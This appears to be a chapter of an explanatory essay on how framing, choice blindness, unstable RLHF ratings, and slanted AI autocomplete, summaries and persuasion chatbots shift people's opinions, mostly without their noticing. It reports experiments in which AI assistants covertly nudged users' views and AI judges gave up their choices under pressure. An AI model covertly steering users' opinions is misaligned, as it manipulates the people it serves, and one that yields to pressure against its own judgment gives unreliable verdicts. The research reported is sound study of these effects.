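Amsalem and Zoizner conclude that politicians can influence people by framing issues, but only to a limited extent, and that citizens are more competent than some scholars think. The comparison between one-sided and competitive studies supports the claim about limited influence, but the claim about competence is less certain. People who return to their original position after hearing both sides may have weighed the arguments well, or the effects of two equally strong frames may have cancelled out.

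### One speaker and no rival

Many of these limits depend on someone else responding with a competing view. They may not apply when Marta gets all her information about an issue from one source, such as a friend who follows politics, the only newspaper in town, or an AI system that summarises the news for her. In those cases, it seems reasonable to expect framing effects closer to the medium effects found in one-sided experiments than to the small effects found when frames compete.

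That is an inference, because the experiments in this section did not study people who rely on a single source over a long period, and the comparison between one-sided and competitive studies mixes experiments on different issues. Even a lone speaker may fail to sway Marta if she distrusts the speaker or already has a firm opinion. She can also supply the other side herself. In a review of framing research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) stress that framing effects are not inevitable, because people can always reframe an issue to themselves. But Marta can do this only if she knows or can work out another way of looking at the issue, which is hard if she has only just heard of it.

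A lone speaker can also repeat a message before its effect fades. If the effect lasts ten days, the speaker can repeat the message on the ninth, and people will have heard no competing message in the meantime. Repetition added little in Chong and Druckman's experiment on urban growth, but participants read everything in one session, so the effect of the first message had no time to fade.

Marta could ask the speaker for the other side, but the speaker would choose which opposing argument to give her. An advocate of the land value tax might pair a strong argument for it, that it encourages owners to build on vacant land, with a weak argument against it, that the forms would be confusing. Marta would have heard an argument from each side, but in Chong and Druckman's experiments a strong frame beat a weak one. If the same holds here, she would end up about where the advocate wanted her, and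 perhaps more confident because she had asked.

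## People who defend a choice they did not make

People will defend a view they never expressed if they believe they just expressed it. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden found this by secretly changing people's answers and then asking for their reasons.

### The swapped photograph

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The researcher then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the person to explain the choice. Each person did this 15 times, and three times the researcher used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

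People missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment, according to a later study, *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Some people gave reasons that were true only of the face they had rejected. Others praised features that were not in the photograph they were holding. The British Psychological Society reports that explanations of swapped and unswapped photographs did not differ in emotion, detail or confidence. The researchers call this effect choice blindness.

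*How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presents the card trick as a way to continue the work of the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people know little about the causes of their own judgments. In one of their experiments, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. Still, any one person's stated reason could have been correct. The card trick rules this out when someone cites a feature found only in the rejected photograph, because that feature can't be why they chose the other one.

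Most people don't have settled views about a stranger's face, and the two faces may have seemed almost equally attractive. The same objection applies to a supermarket version described in *Magic on the Menu*. Shoppers chose between two jams and then tasted what they thought was their choice again, but the researchers had turned over the double-ended jar, so the shoppers got the other jam.

People may also keep better track of what they did than of what they wanted. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that when people reached the outcome they wanted through an incorrect action, they rejected that outcome with very high confidence.

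### Reversed answers to moral questions

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the procedure on opinions that people might care about more. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as government surveillance of email.

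The researchers printed reversed versions of survey statements on the first page and covered them with a slip of paper showing the originals. When people folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of glue and came off, exposing the reversed statements. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had given an 8 to a ban on surveillance now saw an 8 beside a statement that the government should be allowed to conduct surveillance.

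The researcher asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed, and restated each view to avoid misunderstanding ("so you do agree that..."). People noticed about 41% of the reversals immediately, usually saying they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. They said afterwards that something had felt wrong about a few more. 69% of people missed at least one of their two reversals.

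Three independent raters then read transcripts of the explanations without knowing which answers the researchers had reversed. They agreed that 53% of the participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once. The arguments also matched the strength of the false answers. When the raters guessed each participant's rating from the transcript alone, their guesses correlated at 0.71 with the reversed ratings and at 0.59 with the unaltered ones.

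Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that people who miss a reversal had no real opinion, because that would mean about half of Swedes had no view on the most prominent moral issues in the news. They don't want to blame the rating scale either, since people defended the reversed answers convincingly.

Perhaps people trust a written record more than their memory. If Marta saw her own mark beside a statement opposing the land tax, she might assume she had misread the statement the first time and start thinking of reasons to oppose the tax. In Zaller and Feldman's model she would find some, because most people have reasons on both sides of an issue. Her original opinion would then be real, but not firm enough to make her doubt the record.

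### Political answers before an election

The Lund group repeated the experiment in the final weeks of the 2010 Swedish election, during a close race between a left-wing and a right-wing coalition (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*). They asked people how they intended to vote and how far they agreed with 12 policies that divided the coalitions, such as higher petrol taxes. While each of 113 people filled in the form, the researcher secretly completed a copy that favoured the other coalition, then stuck it over the original answers. Another 47 people kept their own answers.

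The researcher changed about seven answers per person and asked each person to explain about four of them. People corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 47% of people corrected none. The researcher then laid a coloured sheet over the form, and the two of them added up how many answers favoured each coalition. In 92% of cases the total contradicted the person's original leaning, and all of these people accepted it as their own.

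Finally, people marked their voting intention again on a 100 mm line. Those with altered answers moved an average of 15.9 mm towards the coalition their false total favoured, compared with 1.7 mm for those with unaltered answers.

Hall and colleagues conclude that up to 48% of participants were willing to consider changing coalitions, although polls put the share of undecided voters at about 10%. The polls count only undecided voters, while the 48% also includes people whose voting intentions changed during the experiment. Only 10% of participants switched sides. Another 19% went from decided to undecided, 6% went from undecided to decided, and 12% were undecided both before and after. About 18% of the sample were undecided from the start, so it was already more open than the electorate in the polls. The shift in voting intentions is still large for an experiment in which nobody argued for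 either side.

The experiment can't show how much of this came from defending the false answers, because everyone in the altered group both gave reasons and saw the total. It also measured voting intentions within the same interview. There is some evidence of later effects on simpler choices. Johansson and colleagues (2014) found that swapped preferences for faces carried over into people's later choices. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) also describes findings that people liked the swapped-in option more, but only seconds after choosing.

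The political result has not held up everywhere. Rieznik and colleagues ran a version in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). In the United States, Strandberg and colleagues gave voters false feedback that made them look more open to competing candidates, and 94% accepted the altered answers (*Depolarizing American voters*, 2020). The researchers claim only that this made people see themselves as more open "at least momentarily".

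### Noticing without objecting

Some people may notice a swap and keep quiet out of politeness or embarrassment. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the photograph experiment ruled this out. In the moral survey, the researchers made it easy to object, since anyone can misread a form. Afterwards, they asked increasingly pointed questions and then showed people how the trick worked. By then, anyone embarrassed at having defended a view they had not chosen had a reason to claim they had noticed, but few did. Most seemed surprised and curious.

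But people could register a swap without being able to report it. In the Argentine study, people were less confident about altered answers than unaltered ones, even when they had not noticed the change. A 2025 study of pupil size also suggests that some apparent blindness is covert detection. Covert detection makes "blindness" a slightly misleading name, but it doesn't explain why people argued for the altered answers. Someone who was only being polite could have given a vague reply, but more than half the people in the park argued clearly for the opposite view.

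### Whether firm views are harder to swap

If choice blindness depends on unformed opinions, people with firm views should catch more swaps. The evidence is mixed. In the moral survey, people with more extreme ratings noticed more reversals, and in the Argentine study, answers with strong agreement were very hard to swap. But participants in the moral survey still missed 31% of the reversals of ratings at the ends of the scale.

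Reversals of extreme ratings were also bigger, which may have made them easier to spot. Reversing a rating of 9 changed it by eight points, while reversing a 6 changed it by only two. The election study counts against this explanation, because the size of the change made no difference to whether people in that study corrected it.

People's general descriptions of themselves poorly predicted whether they would catch a reversal. Those who said they had strong moral opinions caught no more reversals than others. Before the Swedish election, neither people's political engagement nor their certainty about their political views predicted corrections. Someone can be certain about politics in general but have given little thought to nuclear power.

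People who were more certain how they would vote were no more likely to correct their altered answers, but they were somewhat less likely to change their voting intention at the end. About half of those whose intention did not change said they were going by their ideological identity or past votes, so they could be wrong about their own answers on particular policies and still stay with their party.

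### Swapped chatbot answers

Chatbot developers ask people for a huge number of choices, often about text they have never seen before. In the usual RLHF task, a rater reads a user's message and two possible replies, then picks the better one. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives each reply a score r. The standard formula, called the Bradley-Terry model, turns scores into the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

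P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A scores one point higher, and 98% when A scores four points higher. The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that get high scores, which can include replies that agree with the user.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) added a choice-blindness trick to this task. Fifty online raters each judged 20 pairs of replies from a public set of ratings collected by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. After some choices, Wu showed them one reply on a new page, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to justify the choice. Four times per rater, it was the reply they had rejected.

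The raters noticed only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. In one case, a rater chose a reply explaining that "morning star" refers to the planet Venus. The page then swapped in a worse reply, which called Lucifer himself a planet, and the rater praised it as "specific and accurate".

| Study | What the researchers changed | Noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, 2005 | Photographs of faces | 13% |
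| Hall and colleagues, 2012 | Answers on moral principles | 34% |
| Hall and colleagues, 2012 | Answers on current moral issues | 49% |
| Hall and colleagues, 2013 | Answers on election policies | 22% |
| Wu | Chatbot replies | 9% |

People noticed swaps least often with faces and chatbot replies, which they were least likely to have views on beforehand. That fits the idea that less formed preferences are easier to swap unnoticed, but the procedures also differed. For instance, Wu's raters could no longer see both replies, and people may read less carefully when working through a list on a screen.

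The justifications also suggest that many raters kept their original preference after the swap. In 69 cases (34.5%), the reasons matched the reply the rater had originally chosen. They matched the swapped-in reply in only 42 cases, and 71 justifications were too vague to match either. Perhaps some raters skimmed the new page and wrote down what they remembered. AI systems did most of the sorting of justifications, although Wu reports a manual check.

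This is a small study by a single author. The 18 detections came from 11 people, and the other 39 missed all four of their swaps, so the 200 swaps amount to fewer than 200 independent observations.

Raters in the experiment missed 91% of the swaps, which shows that they seldom protest when someone misreports their choice. This is only indirect evidence that they would choose differently another time. The 91% figure is also not an error rate for RLHF, because in ordinary rating work nobody swaps the replies, and the system records a rater's choice before asking for any reasons.

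Wu also tested AI judges, which developers sometimes use in place of human raters. Fifteen language models each picked a reply, and Wu then calmly told them that they had picked the other one. Nine almost never accepted this, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. The models could reread the reasons they had given for their choice. When Wu had them give only a letter at first, four models accepted the false report much more often, with DeepSeek-R1 rising from 1.5% to 52%.

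Pressure swayed models far more often than false reports of their choices did. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice 91% of the time. The fifteen models tested included small and older ones such as GPT-4o-mini, so newer judge models may be harder to sway.

### How wrong labels affect a reward model

To see how much unreliable ratings matter, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 pairs of replies after reversing the recorded choice in up to half of them. One model had 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and the other had 2 billion.

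Developers often check a reward model by measuring its accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the reply that people preferred. Accuracy showed little of the damage from reversed labels. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, and with 30% reversed it fell by 4.5 points. But the average gap between the two replies' scores halved once about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model, or 33% for the larger one.

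Suppose 90% of raters prefer reply A to reply B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting scores are 2.2 points apart, because ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. If someone reverses 30% of the labels at random, the share recorded as preferring A falls to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%, and the gap shrinks to ln(0.66/0.34) ≈ 0.7. A model fitted to these labels still ranks A first and counts as accurate, but its scores understate how strongly raters prefer A.

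Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. The model trained with half the labels reversed picked replies that were no better than random, as judged by a model trained on the original labels. Yet the corrupted model's scores for its picks rose as it had more replies to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would think the replies were improving.

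The damage also depended on which labels were wrong. Both models lost nearly all of what they had learned when Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gap between scores, but kept most of it when the reversed labels were on the 30% with the biggest gap.

Wu's explanation is that close calls contribute most to what a reward model learns. During training, each pair adjusts the scores in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model already gives to the recorded choice. Once the model has learned an easy pair, P might be 0.98, and a close call with P = 0.5 would then have 25 times as much effect as that pair.

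This can't be the full explanation, because reversing an easy pair makes P tiny and the pair's effect very large. Perhaps other pairs offset those errors. Many of them reflect the same obvious preference, such as for a relevant reply over an irrelevant one, but few reflect any particular fine distinction.

Raters' choices seem likely to be least stable on close calls. If they are, random errors will understate the harm. But Wu's evidence for this pattern comes only from the AI judges, because the 50 people in the swap experiment never said how strongly they preferred each reply.

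### Raters who contradict themselves

Repeated ratings give more direct evidence than swaps do. Ghafouri and colleagues used two public datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies during conversations, and in PluriHarms, they scored how harmful various requests were. In each dataset, the researchers found pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored, and they called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart.

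In the main count, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. An appendix gives 55% for a much larger set of PRISM pairs, so the true rate for PRISM is unclear.

One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, as 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, but 0 to a very similar request in different words. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of the scores differed by more than 30 points.

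The researchers then sorted by hand 44 cases in which a PRISM rater had given clearly different scores to an identical reply. They called 25 non-attitudes and 14 constructed preferences. All 18 cases involving greetings and other generic content counted as non-attitudes, mostly because the researchers' definition of a non-attitude depends partly on the content. Since they started from inconsistent ratings, the figures don't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

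When the researchers removed inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. They used a different measure of inconsistency for this result. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how widely each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random groups of the same rater's scores. A ratio well below 1 means that a rater scores prompts on the same theme more similarly than random prompts, which they take as a sign of stable preferences.

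The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the less consistent half can reverse a verdict. Suppose the consistent half would typically give a prompt 56 and the other half 43. If the cut-off for "harmful" is 50 and only five people rate each prompt, as in the researchers' simulation, the verdict depends on which half most of the five come from.

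However, the measure has a serious weakness because it compares scores for different prompts. A careful rater who gives 5 to an innocent question about privacy and 95 to a request for help with stalking will look inconsistent, while someone who gives every privacy prompt 80 will look reliable. Some of the "inconsistent" raters may have been paying closer attention, so the stricter verdicts aren't necessarily better.

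The 18.6% is also uncertain. According to the appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent raters counted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent ones did. If the percentage refers to the 17, there were about 91 prompts. If it combines the 17 and the 11, there were about 150, and removing the less consistent raters changed only 11% of verdicts.

### Whether to keep unstable ratings

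Even a rater who often changes their mind can provide some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks reply A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that a developer can reasonably train on it. Combining raters' choices also helps. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of picking the better reply, a majority of five will pick it 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

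But developers often collect just one rating per pair, and averaging several ratings helps only when their errors are independent. If a technical phrase makes a request sound more dangerous to everyone, adding raters makes the wrong answer look more certain. Besides discounting non-attitudes, Ghafouri and colleagues would therefore treat constructed preferences with caution and find out which features of the wording or layout affect them. They have not yet shown that any of these steps improves the reward model.

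They couldn't find a way to screen out unreliable raters in advance, because age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the inconsistency. They recommend showing raters 5% to 8% of the items twice, with at least 20 others in between, and letting them answer "unsure". Pollsters found long ago that such an option removes many answers from people with no opinion. In RLHF it could also remove many judgments between closely matched responses. That would help if those judgments were mostly guesses, but if they were not, the reward model would lose some of its most informative examples.

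## AI writing suggestions and AI summaries

The Lund researchers had to trick people into defending answers they had never given. An AI writing assistant can add words to someone's answer openly, by offering to finish the sentence. If Marta begins an email to her council with "In my view, a land value tax", the assistant might suggest "would finally get the empty lots built on", which she can accept by pressing a key. The suggestion contains an opinion about the tax, although she only wanted help with typing.

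### Suggestions that favour one side

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested AI writing suggestions in two experiments with 2,582 people in total. They published the results in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in some detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

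In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others got suggestions for how to continue as they typed, from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that the researchers had set up to favour testing. The suggestions were about 24 words long, and people could accept them by pressing the tab key. A third group got no suggestions but read a list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then took a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise the survey's purpose.

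On a five-point scale, people who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who had written unaided. The list of arguments had a weaker effect.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people each wrote about one of four issues: the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the assistant used GPT-4, and its suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the issue. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the example of a participant who was asked whether the death penalty should be illegal and typed "In my view". The assistant completed the sentence with the argument that it should be illegal because the American constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. The researchers had collected everyone's opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how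 far each person's views shifted. Participants who used the assistant moved towards its position, unlike those who wrote unaided.

About three-quarters of the people who got suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", Science News reports, and most rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

The method came from an earlier study by members of the same group, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), which asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided, a third received GPT-3 suggestions in favour of social media, and a third received suggestions against it. In a survey afterwards, 35% of the unaided writers said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had received favourable suggestions. This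 effect was small (d = 0.22), and the critical suggestions had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19). The suggestions had a much larger effect on the opinions expressed in the posts themselves (about d = 0.5).

When a participant argued firmly against the model's assigned side, the model's suggestions often began to support the participant's view instead. To prevent this, the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence.

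Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions beforehand, because people might then have felt bound by their answers. They asked at the end what people had thought before the task, and found that the assistant had shifted those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Some participants seem to have remembered their old opinion as closer to their new one than it was. This could partly explain why so few noticed any influence, since people who believe they have always held a view won't notice that it changed. It also makes the later study's measurements from weeks before useful, because they don't rely on memory.

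People were more likely to notice the assistant's slant when it disagreed with them. In that case, 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with only 10% when it agreed. Still, more than half of the people it disagreed with called its suggestions balanced and reasonable.

### Whether people persuade themselves by writing

Williams-Ceci's team expected an effect because older experiments had found that getting people to write something can change what they think. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team's experiments could not show how this happens, and offered three possible explanations.

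Marta might notice that her email praises the tax more warmly than she would have, feel uneasy about the mismatch, and adjust her opinion to fit. Psychologists call this unease cognitive dissonance. Or she might reread the email and conclude that she must be in favour, much as she would infer a stranger's opinion from a letter. This is self-perception theory, which Jakesch and colleagues note applies to people without strongly formed attitudes. Something similar may have happened in the choice-blindness experiments, where people trusted a written record of their answers. The last possibility is biased scanning, in which the suggestions keep bringing one side's arguments to mind, so she draws on those when she answers the survey. This is close to Zaller and Feldman's sampling model, and it doesn't require her to write anything.

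About 30% of the people with the assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. This suggests that people were not simply persuaded by the words they accepted. Those who accepted none chose to do so, so they were not a random group, but this probably makes the result more impressive. In the social media study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text, so those who accepted nothing about testing may have started out less keen on testing than average.

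The result doesn't rule out self-persuasion, though, because people can take up an idea without using the suggested words. Someone who ignores a suggestion about cruel and unusual punishment may still write a paragraph about cruelty. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*. When they showed people AI summaries of online discussions, people's own comments became closer in meaning to the summaries. Williams-Ceci thinks more slanted writing also contributed to the effect in her experiments.

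The group that read the arguments as a list provides slightly more informative evidence. They also wrote an essay and had seen the model's arguments, so if information were all that mattered, their opinions should have shifted as much as those of the people with the assistant, but they shifted less. However, they read the arguments only once, before writing, while the assistant kept offering new ones until the essay was finished. The assistant's arguments were therefore fresher when the survey began, which would also matter under biased scanning.

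Jakesch and colleagues make another argument against a purely informational explanation. People's posts leaned towards the assistant's side by about the same amount throughout. If good arguments had gradually won people over, the last sentences should have shown more influence than the first. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the first suggestion could already contain an argument, and because people can write a slanted sentence without changing their minds. Jakesch and colleagues also point out that the model strongly influenced people who often accepted its text. But those people were more likely to agree with it from the start.

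Laziness explains only part of the change in the posts. People who finished in under 160 seconds wrote the most slanted posts, but those who took four to six minutes still leaned towards the assistant's side (d = 0.34). On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant.

An assistant's suggestions can shift people's opinions even when they don't accept the suggestions, but we can't tell whether people have to be writing for this to happen. A better test would show the same suggestions, at the same moments, to people who were only watching someone else's essay appear on the screen. If their opinions shifted as much as the writers' did, writing would not be necessary for the effect.

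### Why warnings did not help

Most people in the first experiment had not noticed the slant, so the researchers thought pointing it out might help. In the second experiment, they warned some people before the task that the suggestions were biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither group's opinions shifted any less. Science News reports that a disclaimer like ChatGPT's, which tells users it can make mistakes, did not help either. The researchers were surprised, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation. The experiment split 1,097 people into several groups, so it could have missed a small benefit, but it showed no sign of a large one.

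Nobody has established why the warnings failed. One plausible reason is that Marta learns from a warning that the assistant is biased, but not which of her thoughts came from it. The argument about empty lots is fair whoever raises it, and she might well have thought of it herself. To correct for the assistant's influence, she would also need to know how large it was, and most people in these experiments believed there was none. By the time she gets a warning afterwards, she has already written the email and perhaps drawn her own conclusions from it.

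Warnings can work when people have a way to check the AI's suggestions. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports three experiments in which people classified items with help from an AI system that made systematic errors. Warned participants were less likely to repeat those errors when they later worked alone. In one experiment, though, the warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions while the AI was still advising them. A wary participant could catch a bad suggestion in these tasks because each item had a correct classification, which an essay about the death penalty does not have.

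A more specific warning may also work better. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a chatbot that openly argued with people was less persuasive when they were told that its training data favoured the other party. Such a warning gives people a specific reason for distrust, as a tabloid's name did in Druckman's experiments on news frames. Williams-Ceci suspects that, to work, warnings about writing assistants would have to appear next to the biased suggestions as people write.

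Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies of writing assistants, told Science News that he writes down his thoughts before he turns to an AI system, so that "at least I know that the seed [of the idea] is mine". The autocomplete experiments didn't test whether this helps, but other research gives some reason to think it would. In Chong and Druckman's work on the Patriot Act, people who formed an opinion early held on to it better, and in query theory the first reasons to come to mind crowd out later ones.

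### A summary of a strike few people remember

The researchers in both autocomplete studies slanted their assistants on purpose, and Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to see how much influence was possible. Most people who ask a chatbot for facts don't ask it to slant its answer. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot's answer can influence users' opinions even without such a request.

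The researchers had 1,912 Americans read about two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a series of student protests in 1968, led by the Third World Liberation Front, which demanded courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour. Each participant read either Wikipedia's account or one of three summaries by GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time. The researchers gave the model the role of a historian and teacher for the default summary, and a liberal or a conservative outlook for the other two. All the summaries were factually accurate.

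Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether school curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Text | Average score | Difference from Wikipedia (d) | Groups with a clear shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| Default GPT-4o | 3.57 | 0.14 | None |
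| Liberal GPT-4o | 3.67 | 0.28 | Liberals, moderates and conservatives |
| Conservative GPT-4o | 3.36 | −0.13 | Conservatives |

These shifts are small. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.14 means that a random reader of the default summary would be more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For the liberal summary, the figure is about 58%.

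The liberal summary moved all three groups, including conservatives, by about 0.2 points. The conservative summary had a statistically clear effect only on people who were already conservative. Shu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may write less convincingly when the requested slant conflicts with its own leanings. That could explain the different results even if liberal and conservative readers respond to slant in the same way.

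The default result is harder to interpret. The summary moved the whole sample slightly, but the shift was not significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. This may be only because small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups. However, a further analysis gave moderate support for no effect in each group, and if no group had moved, the whole sample could not have moved either. The overall result is weak evidence of an effect until someone replicates it.

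The comparison also can't show on its own whether the model leans left or Wikipedia leans right. Shu and colleagues found that the model's summaries of other events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans, also tended to have a liberal framing, even with a simpler instruction. This supports their view that the lean comes from the model. The finding may not hold for other or later models.

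*Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), which reports on the same two events and apparently the same participants, found that people remembered more facts from the AI summaries than from Wikipedia, even when the summaries were politically slanted. A reader of a slanted summary could therefore learn more about the Seattle strike, become slightly more favourable to strikes, and have no obvious reason to feel misled.

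### Obscure events and familiar ones

The researchers picked the Seattle strike partly because most Americans would not know the key facts about it. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that this unfamiliarity was probably why they found any effect. He would have expected no effect for the September 11, 2001 attacks or the January 6 riot at the US Capitol, because many people already have firm opinions about them.

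That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment can't confirm it because it did not include a well-known event. The strike was unfamiliar, but the questions afterwards were about strikes in general and what schools should teach, and many participants must have already had opinions on those. A little-known event may be a useful way to change opinions on familiar issues, because readers have no other account of the event to compare with the one they are given. A fair test would use both obscure and famous events in the same experiment and measure people's opinions on the related issues first.

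### Summaries at the top of a search page

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, measured familiarity, though not in advance. They showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified foods. For each topic, every page had the same twelve results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw a GPT-4o summary of about 100 words, at the top or in the middle of the page, that covered only the benefits or only the harms.

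The summaries drew only on what was already on the page, so people who saw one had no more facts available than people who didn't. That makes the summaries close to a pure emphasis frame, but they still shifted ratings of the product or practice. On a six-point scale, the average rating was 3.43 among people who saw no summary, 3.81 among those who saw a summary of benefits (d = 0.25) and 3.05 among those who saw a summary of harms (d = 0.27).

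Summaries of harms also changed how likely people said they were to consume the product and what they thought of related policies, but summaries of benefits had no statistically clear effect on either. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle, though this was clear only for summaries of harms. Position made no detectable difference to intentions or policy views.

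After seeing the page, participants rated how familiar they were with the topic's health effects, from 1 to 6. Summaries of benefits changed attitudes more among people who were less familiar with the topic, and the effect was 0.19 points smaller for each extra point of familiarity (p = 0.003). If the effect was about 0.38 points at average familiarity, it would be about 0.57 for someone one point below average and 0.19 for someone one point above. The effect on intentions was also larger among less familiar people. Familiarity made no detectable difference to how much summaries of harms changed attitudes (p = 0.63).

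Xu and colleagues conclude that AI summaries are especially persuasive for people who know less about a topic, but their results support this only for summaries of benefits. They had not predicted the pattern, and familiarity was one of several things they explored, although the p-value of 0.003 makes chance alone an unlikely explanation. A bigger problem is that they asked about familiarity after people had seen the page. A confident summary could make readers feel that they know a topic well, or show them how little they knew.

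The result could also reflect how favorable people's opinions already were, rather than how well formed they were. Suppose people who know a lot about raw milk tend to like it. A summary of benefits can't raise their opinion much, because it is already high, but a summary of harms can still lower it. Familiarity would then seem to protect people against praise but not criticism, which is what the study found. Measuring attitudes before people saw the page would settle this. A warning about kidney failure may also get people's attention however much they have read about milk. And people can be familiar with a topic without having a formed opinion on it.

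### Measured within minutes

None of these studies measured lasting change. Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked for opinions weeks before their second experiment but not weeks after it. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people in the same session as the writing task, and thought the shift was probably temporary. Shu and colleagues asked for opinions soon after people read the text, as did Xu and colleagues.

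The effects could fade quickly, as those of Druckman and Nelson's articles on campaign finance did within about ten days. But each participant used an assistant or read a set of summaries only once, while many people now do so every day. Karell thinks small effects could add up with frequent use, according to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026). Repeated messages could also just renew the effect without making it larger, and none of these experiments can show which happens.

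People's writing can keep expressing an opinion after they have stopped holding it. In the social media study, the assistant changed people's posts about twice as much as their opinions, and Jakesch and colleagues point out that other people read such posts. If Marta sends the council an email containing the assistant's argument, the councillors will count it as her view, even if she is unsure again by the time they meet.

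## Chatbots instructed to persuade

A writing assistant can favour one side without arguing for it, but researchers have also instructed chatbots to persuade people of one side. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested such chatbots before elections in three countries and a Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs. The chatbots changed people's views much more on the drugs question than on the US presidency, as we would expect if less settled opinions are easier to change, but the experiments differed in several other ways.

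### Presidents and psychedelics

Before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans marked their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They also picked the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and wrote about it. A chatbot then argued for one of the candidates, chosen at random, over three rounds of messages. The researchers gave it the person's written answers and let it search the web. Afterwards, people who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot were 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who had talked to the pro-Harris one. The gap was about 3.8 points for conversations about policy and about 2 points for those about personality.

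Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada, with 1,530 people, and Poland, with 2,118. All the conversations were about policy. The researchers restricted some chatbots, for example by instructing them not to use facts. Among people who talked to an unrestricted chatbot, the gap was about 10 points in both countries.

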